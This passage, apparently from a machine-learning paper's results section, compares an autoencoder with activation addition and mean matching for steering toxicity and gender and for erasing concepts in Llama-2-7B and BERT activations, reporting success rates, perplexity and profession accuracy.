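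In this experiment, the topic of a prompt alone predicted its toxicity label 71.4% of the time, with chance at 50%. A vector or decoder trained on these labels can therefore reduce toxicity partly by changing the subject, which is a good reason to compare methods at equal topicality.

The gender results are less favourable to the autoencoder. When Llama-2-7B continued biographies, activation addition made words of the target gender more likely than words of the original gender in 92.6% of cases, with a perplexity of 2.36. The autoencoder, added in the same way with $\beta = 1$, did so in 89.5% of cases, with a perplexity of 2.46, but it left no words of the original gender in the text, while activation addition left three. In a test on BERT's activations for biographies, the autoencoder's output replaced the activation, and a fixed classifier predicted the new gender in 99.92% of cases. Mean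 matching, which only adds $\delta$, reached 99.97%, and profession accuracy was 78.2% with both methods.

The autoencoder erases more thoroughly than linear methods. On BERT, neural networks predicted gender from its codes about 56% of the time, close to the 53.7% from always guessing the majority, while profession accuracy stayed around 74%. At that level of erasure, the best earlier nonlinear eraser kept profession accuracy at only 56% to 61%. In two other datasets, of tweets labelled by dialect, the codes retained some dependence on the erased concept. A statistical test never detected this dependence with 1,000 held-out codes, but detected it in about half of its runs with 5,000.
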